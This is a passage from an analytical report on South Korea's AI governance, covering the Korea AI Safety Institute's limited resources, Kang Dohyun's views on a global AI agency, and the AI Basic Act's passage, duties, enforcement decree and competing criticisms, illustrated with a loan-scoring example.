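The staff figures are not strictly comparable, because the Korean number leaves out policy and research staff. The difference in money is clearer, as the ministry's 2026 GPU order is worth more than 230 times the institute's annual budget. The institute uses five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee's office said this was too little to test the largest models thoroughly.

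Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over hiring. This would reduce the conflict created by the ministry's two roles, but it would not by itself give the institute access to models before release. Kim considers this lack of access a major unsolved problem.

Agreements with foreign developers may help. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic in June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI that month. They cover cooperation on subjects such as testing methods and Korean-language safety. But Kim was still calling for better access in November, and said South Korea would need diplomacy and new rules to get it.

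He also wants a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that an agent under test cannot damage other systems. The institute plans to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI.

### Kang's view of a global AI agency

The network is close to the kind of cooperation Kang favoured in his July 2024 interview. Yoon had proposed a new international organisation, possibly under the UN, to set norms for digital technology. Kang told Yoo that the proposal remained valid as an ultimate goal, but that countries should first understand AI's role, benefits and threats better. He said they "may reach the conclusion" that they need a new agency.

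Until then, he wanted governments to use existing forums: the UN, groups of countries such as the G7, G20 and OECD, and meetings on particular subjects. Kang and Yoon differed mainly over the order of events. Yoon wanted an organisation that would develop norms, while Kang expected countries to find common ground before creating one.

The network's history gives some support to waiting before creating a global inspectorate. The network's members changed their priorities and leadership within about a year without renegotiating a treaty, and the United States stayed. They still disagree about basic questions of testing, and an inspectorate would have little to enforce if its members could not agree on what a test result meant.

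But Kang did not say what evidence would justify an agency, so his position could excuse indefinite delay. The existing forums also have gaps, since China belongs to the UN and the G20 but not to the G7, the OECD or the network of institutes. In September 2026, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of serious AI accidents, but China had not publicly taken a position. Even if they agreed, neither would readily let the other inspect its most important systems.

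On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework would not necessarily require a new agency, and Kang had named the UN as one of the places for discussion, but the deadline is harder to reconcile with Kang's advice to wait for more certainty. Waiting was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now that governments are discussing how to handle serious accidents. They could agree on reporting and outside testing first and decide later whether to create a permanent agency.

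Kang also thought South Korea could act as a bridge between developed and developing countries, and between those with leading AI developers and those without. He pointed to its rise from poverty to advanced industry within two generations. The institute's early partnerships did more to strengthen ties among rich countries. In November 2024 it planned agreements with the UK, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan. Kenya takes part in the network's joint tests, but that is an achievement of the whole network rather than of the institute alone.

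Kim has since said that South Korea would offer to evaluate the AI systems of the United States and China if they ever needed a third country to do so. He told 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that this was still only a hope, and that South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it.

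## The AI Basic Act, from bill to enforcement

The Korea AI Safety Institute can advise companies but cannot give them orders. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed a month after the institute opened, gave the science ministry that power.

### Kang's case for a law

On 2 April 2024, Kang called for the AI Basic Act to pass that year and grouped it with the repeal of the handset law and a bill to ease limits on large companies under the Software Promotion Act, The Asia Business Daily reported. He presented the AI law as part of a programme for industry.

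Two weeks later, the ministry convened 20 legal experts as a subcommittee of its public-private AI strategy council. Oh Byung-chul, a Yonsei University professor, presented the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans some uses. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*, participants argued that South Korea had its own AI industry and needed different rules. They also wanted the pending bill passed in that session to end uncertainty for investors. Kang said he hoped the group would help companies respond to foreign rules and propose a direction for domestic ones.

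He was more definite in his July interview with Yoo. He said the bill was meant to promote innovation and was "not a law for regulation". It would have "a minimum amount of regulation" and be nothing like the EU's approach. He thought South Korea should build a system for its own circumstances, so it was pointless to ask whether it would follow the American or the European model. He also wanted a statute because, he said, the government needs an established law whenever it carries out a policy.

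### From 19 bills to one Act

The Assembly did not pass the bill that spring. After the April election, members of both main parties introduced new ones, and the science committee eventually merged 19 of them. The committee held a public hearing on AI and digital inclusion on 24 September 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Minister Kang Dohyun Speaking at the Public Hearing* (2024), a captioned photograph, shows Kang answering questions there. It is evidence that he represented the ministry, but the caption does not give his answers, so it does not show whether he influenced the bill's text.

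On 17 December, two weeks after President Yoon's brief declaration of martial law, the bill came before the judiciary committee, where Minister Yoo Sang-im spoke for it. Article 4 excluded AI developed or used for defence or national security and left the scope to be defined by presidential decree. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party said this could exclude almost anything. He asked whether it would cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the recent "insurrection", and suggested treating defence AI as high-impact. The minister replied that this was a basic law and that separate legislation could deal with defence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

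A lawmaker from Yoon's party objected to Article 40, which lets the ministry investigate suspected violations, because the original bills did not include that power. A culture ministry official wanted generative AI developers to disclose lists of their training data. Yoo Sang-im said the government had settled that dispute the same morning, and the committee approved the bill without the change.

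Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December with overwhelming support from both sides, despite Yoon's impeachment. That was five days before the end of the year Kang had named. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and had a year to prepare.

### What the Act requires

The Act covers companies that develop and provide AI, and those that build other firms' AI into their own products or services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these categories do not match the EU's "provider" and "deployer".

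The act's strictest rules on how companies use AI apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed area. The list, as translated into English in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment, and "employment and loan assessments". The government can add areas by decree.

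Companies offering generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, must tell users in advance that the service uses AI and label the output. In its guidance, the ministry allows a simple on-screen notice for content that stays inside a service, such as a chatbot or game, but expects clearer labels on synthetic content that users can download or share. A company may use an invisible, machine-readable mark instead of a visible one. It must then tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content, the Electronic Times reported.

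Operators of the largest AI systems have separate safety duties to identify, assess and reduce risks. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, gives three criteria for these systems: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on basic rights.

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it reached 1 trillion won in total revenue in the previous year, 10 billion won in AI service revenue, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

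The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them or suspend a service. It can fine companies that fail to disclose AI use, to appoint a representative or to obey an order, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) contrasts this with a maximum of 35 million euros under the EU's law.

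### A loan application under the Act

Suppose a software company sells a bank an AI service that scores loan applicants. Loan assessment is on the list, so the company must check before launch whether the service is high-impact. The government considers the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible harm to basic rights. If the company is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which replies within 30 days under the draft decree described in The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*.

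Even if a bank employee makes the final decision, someone would still have to work out how much the score influenced the employee.

If the service is high-impact, the company must give notice that the service runs on AI. It also needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, safeguards for users, human oversight and records. It must publish the main points on its website with the name and contact details of the person responsible, though it can withhold trade secrets. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that a company using a developer's system, such as a bank, can rely on the developer's compliance if it does not substantially change how the system works. The company should also try to assess the service's effect on basic rights, but the decree leaves this to the company's discretion.

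The other duties would probably not apply to a credit-scoring model. It needs far less computing power than the safety threshold, and a score is not the sort of content the labelling rules target. But a chatbot that told applicants why they were refused credit would need a label.

The applicant's position is less clear than the company's. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, reads the Act as giving people affected by AI a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a decision. But the Act distinguishes an affected person from a "user", who receives the AI product or service. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry's detailed rules moved protection from affected people towards users, including businesses that deploy AI. The software company might therefore owe more to the bank than to the applicant who was refused a loan, although the bank has much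 more control than the applicant over how the score is used.

The gap could be wider if the bank built the system itself. At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said a lender might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so falls outside both categories of company. The lender might then not tell applicants that AI had influenced a decision, making the decision hard for them to challenge. ZDNet Korea reported that the lawyer was not endorsing this reading and wanted the government to rule it out.

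Penalties are also limited. The ministry could fine the software company for failing to give notice. If the company had no risk management plan, the ministry would first have to order it to write one, and could fine it only if it disobeyed the order.

### How well Kang described the law

Kang's description fits the balance of the text. Of the original 43 articles, 14 promote AI technology and industry, while six contain the main duties for companies. The loan example only partly supports his point about minimal regulation. The company must do substantial work, including assessing the system and publishing its safeguards, but it risks little if it doesn't.

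His contrast with the EU was weaker. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, concludes that South Korea modelled the Act on the EU's and made it less stringent. He says this was because the ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and needed to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. The two laws differ more in severity than in design. Both apply one set of rules across many industries and put heavier duties on sensitive uses, but the Korean Act has no list of banned practices and sets much lower fines.

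South Korea has started regulating some high-risk AI systems before the EU. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027, the lawyer 이 wrote in August 2026. A loan-screening company in Seoul already has duties that its European counterpart does not, although the ministry is not yet fining anyone for ordinary breaches.

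Kang made his claim before the committee had merged the bills, and the investigation power came later. But later additions don't fully explain the law's resemblance to the EU's, which Park traces to the politics behind the legislation. Kang's account of a purely Korean model left those politics out.

### The decree, before and after Kang left

Much of the Act's effect depended on its enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in the details. In January 2025, the ministry promised to prepare the decree and related rules in the first half of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *50 Billion Won 'AI Computing Center' Construction* (2025). These were to cover labelling, high-impact AI and the operation of the new AI bodies.

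Kang retired on 30 June, before a draft had been published. The ministry later attributed the delay to internal coordination and other reasons. The delay that led to the missed deadline occurred partly during his term, but press accounts do not show whether he caused it. The ministry also got new political leaders when the government changed that June.

On 8 August, his successor, Ryu Jemyung, said the rules were "almost complete". Companies worried that they would have too little time. Sunmin Park of Google Korea said only four months would remain even if the details appeared that month, while cloud businesses were thought to need at least a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jemyung Ryu, Vice Minister of Science and ICT*.

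The ministry presented its first draft on 8 September, after consulting more than 80 outside experts over 74 meetings. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations", language close to Kang's. Under the draft, meeting similar duties in other laws would count as meeting those in the Act, and companies would not have to give notice of AI they used only internally. The draft also proposed a guidance period before fines began, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported.

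The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* set a grace period of at least one year for fines. Formal consultation on the draft ran from 12 November to 22 December, and two days later the ministry said it would keep the draft largely unchanged. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised to enforce them flexibly, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

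The Act and decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the ministry had by then extended the grace period to investigations as well as fines. The ministry can still act in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights.

The Assembly had already amended the Act on 31 December 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists changes including a definition of training data, a legal basis for AI research institutes and a larger role for the presidential AI committee. Further provisions took effect on 21 July 2026. Edaily reported that public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy, and that the state must support people who have difficulty using AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (2026) includes three new articles,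 which concern research institutes and help with the cost of using AI. The first revision therefore moved the Act further towards promotion, as Kang had described it.

### Opposite complaints

ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, supports the Act's national strategy but not its rules. It argues that the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include statistical models in spreadsheets. ITIF would limit the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters the provider or user does not know.

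That change would spare companies from treating ordinary software as AI, but it could also exclude a simple credit-scoring formula. A person wrongly refused a loan suffers the same harm whether the formula is simple or complex. The requirement that high-impact AI significantly affect people already excludes many harmless spreadsheets.

ITIF's objection to the computing threshold is stronger, because training compute is a poor guide to how much harm a system will do. The decree partly addresses this by adding criteria for advanced technology and effects on rights. ITIF would go further and have the safety institute test systems after release. It also wants measurable results in each industry instead of self-assessments and reports, which a company could complete without making its product safer.

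Civic groups have the opposite concern, and called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent" (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). The grace period would have an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The ministry argues that companies need time to learn the rules and can get help meanwhile. That is a reasonable case for a first year, particularly since the decree arrived late. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply.

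The Act also does little for individual victims. If an AI service turns someone's photograph into a sexual image, the Act requires a label but not compensation. Victims have some protection from other Korean laws, which punish people who make or watch sexual deepfakes.

The defence exemption remains unresolved. NYCU notes that the EU's AI Act has a similar one, so South Korea is not unusual in excluding military AI. Kim Yong-min raised a stronger objection, that the government could define the exclusion itself. Yoo Sang-im had promised that further legislation could follow if needed. Almost two years later, on 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee agreed to prioritise considering a separate law for defence and security, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

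These complaints are compatible. A law can draw in too many systems and still do too little about the dangerous ones.

### Enforcement in late 2026

For now the ministry mostly answers questions. Its help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect. He wanted binding rules rather than ministry notices to define it. Amazon Web Services, which has an interest in light enforcement, called the Korean approach a reference for other countries, as 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*.

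The treatment of in-house AI shows how uncertain the rules still are. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries requested 19 changes to them. It complained that AI used only inside a company faced the same regulation as services for customers, Busan Ilbo reported. Less than three weeks later, Kang Ji-won warned that lenders might claim in-house AI did not face the same regulation. An exemption for AI that staff use to summarise documents would be easy to justify, but one that covered every internal system would also cover loan screening.

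Lawmakers have proposed both tightening and loosening the act. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage dangerous models, and another would class AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Others would exempt simple photo editing from labelling or divide labelling duties between developers and service providers.

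The presidential committee decided in November to favour amending existing laws over writing new ones, and clarifying companies' duties over adding to them. The decision allows for quick legislation if misuse threatens people's lives or rights and existing law is inadequate. AI agents may raise the question of whether that exception applies. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said at the November seminar that the Act does not adequately divide liability between developers and operators or explain how victims can get compensation. He wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, but also wanted the government to study the costs of any new rule before legislating.

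The minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027. Lee (2026) opposes extending it and proposes phased enforcement with higher fines.
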